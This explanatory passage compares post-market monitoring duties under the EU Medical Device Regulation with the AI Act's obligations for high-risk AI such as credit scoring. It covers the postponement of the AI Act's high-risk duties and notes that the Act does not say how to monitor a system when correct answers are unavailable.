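The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 26, 2021, and covers software with a medical purpose, requires manufacturers to monitor their devices after sale. They must collect and analyze data on each device's performance and safety throughout its life, and their monitoring plan must include indicators and thresholds for reassessing the risks. They must report serious incidents to the authorities, usually within 15 days. They must also report a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents if it could change the balance of benefits and risks. This last requirement amounts to a shift test based on harm that has already occurred.

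The EU's AI Act sets similar duties for high-risk AI, including systems that score people's creditworthiness. Providers must follow a written plan to collect and analyze data on a system's performance throughout its life. Their instructions must give the expected accuracy and any known circumstances that could affect it, much like the declaration the Ariane Board wanted. Organizations that use the system must monitor it, and must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think it presents a risk. The people who oversee it must be able to interrupt it so that it stops in a safe state. Systems like Ariane 5's guidance computers have no safe way to stop in flight, so engineers would have to design such a state first.

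The duties for high-risk AI do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027, for uses the Act itself lists, such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Solozobov points out that the Act's monitoring requirements do not specify how to monitor a system when the correct answers are not available. A lender will therefore have to choose its own tests, thresholds and audits, and be able to justify them.
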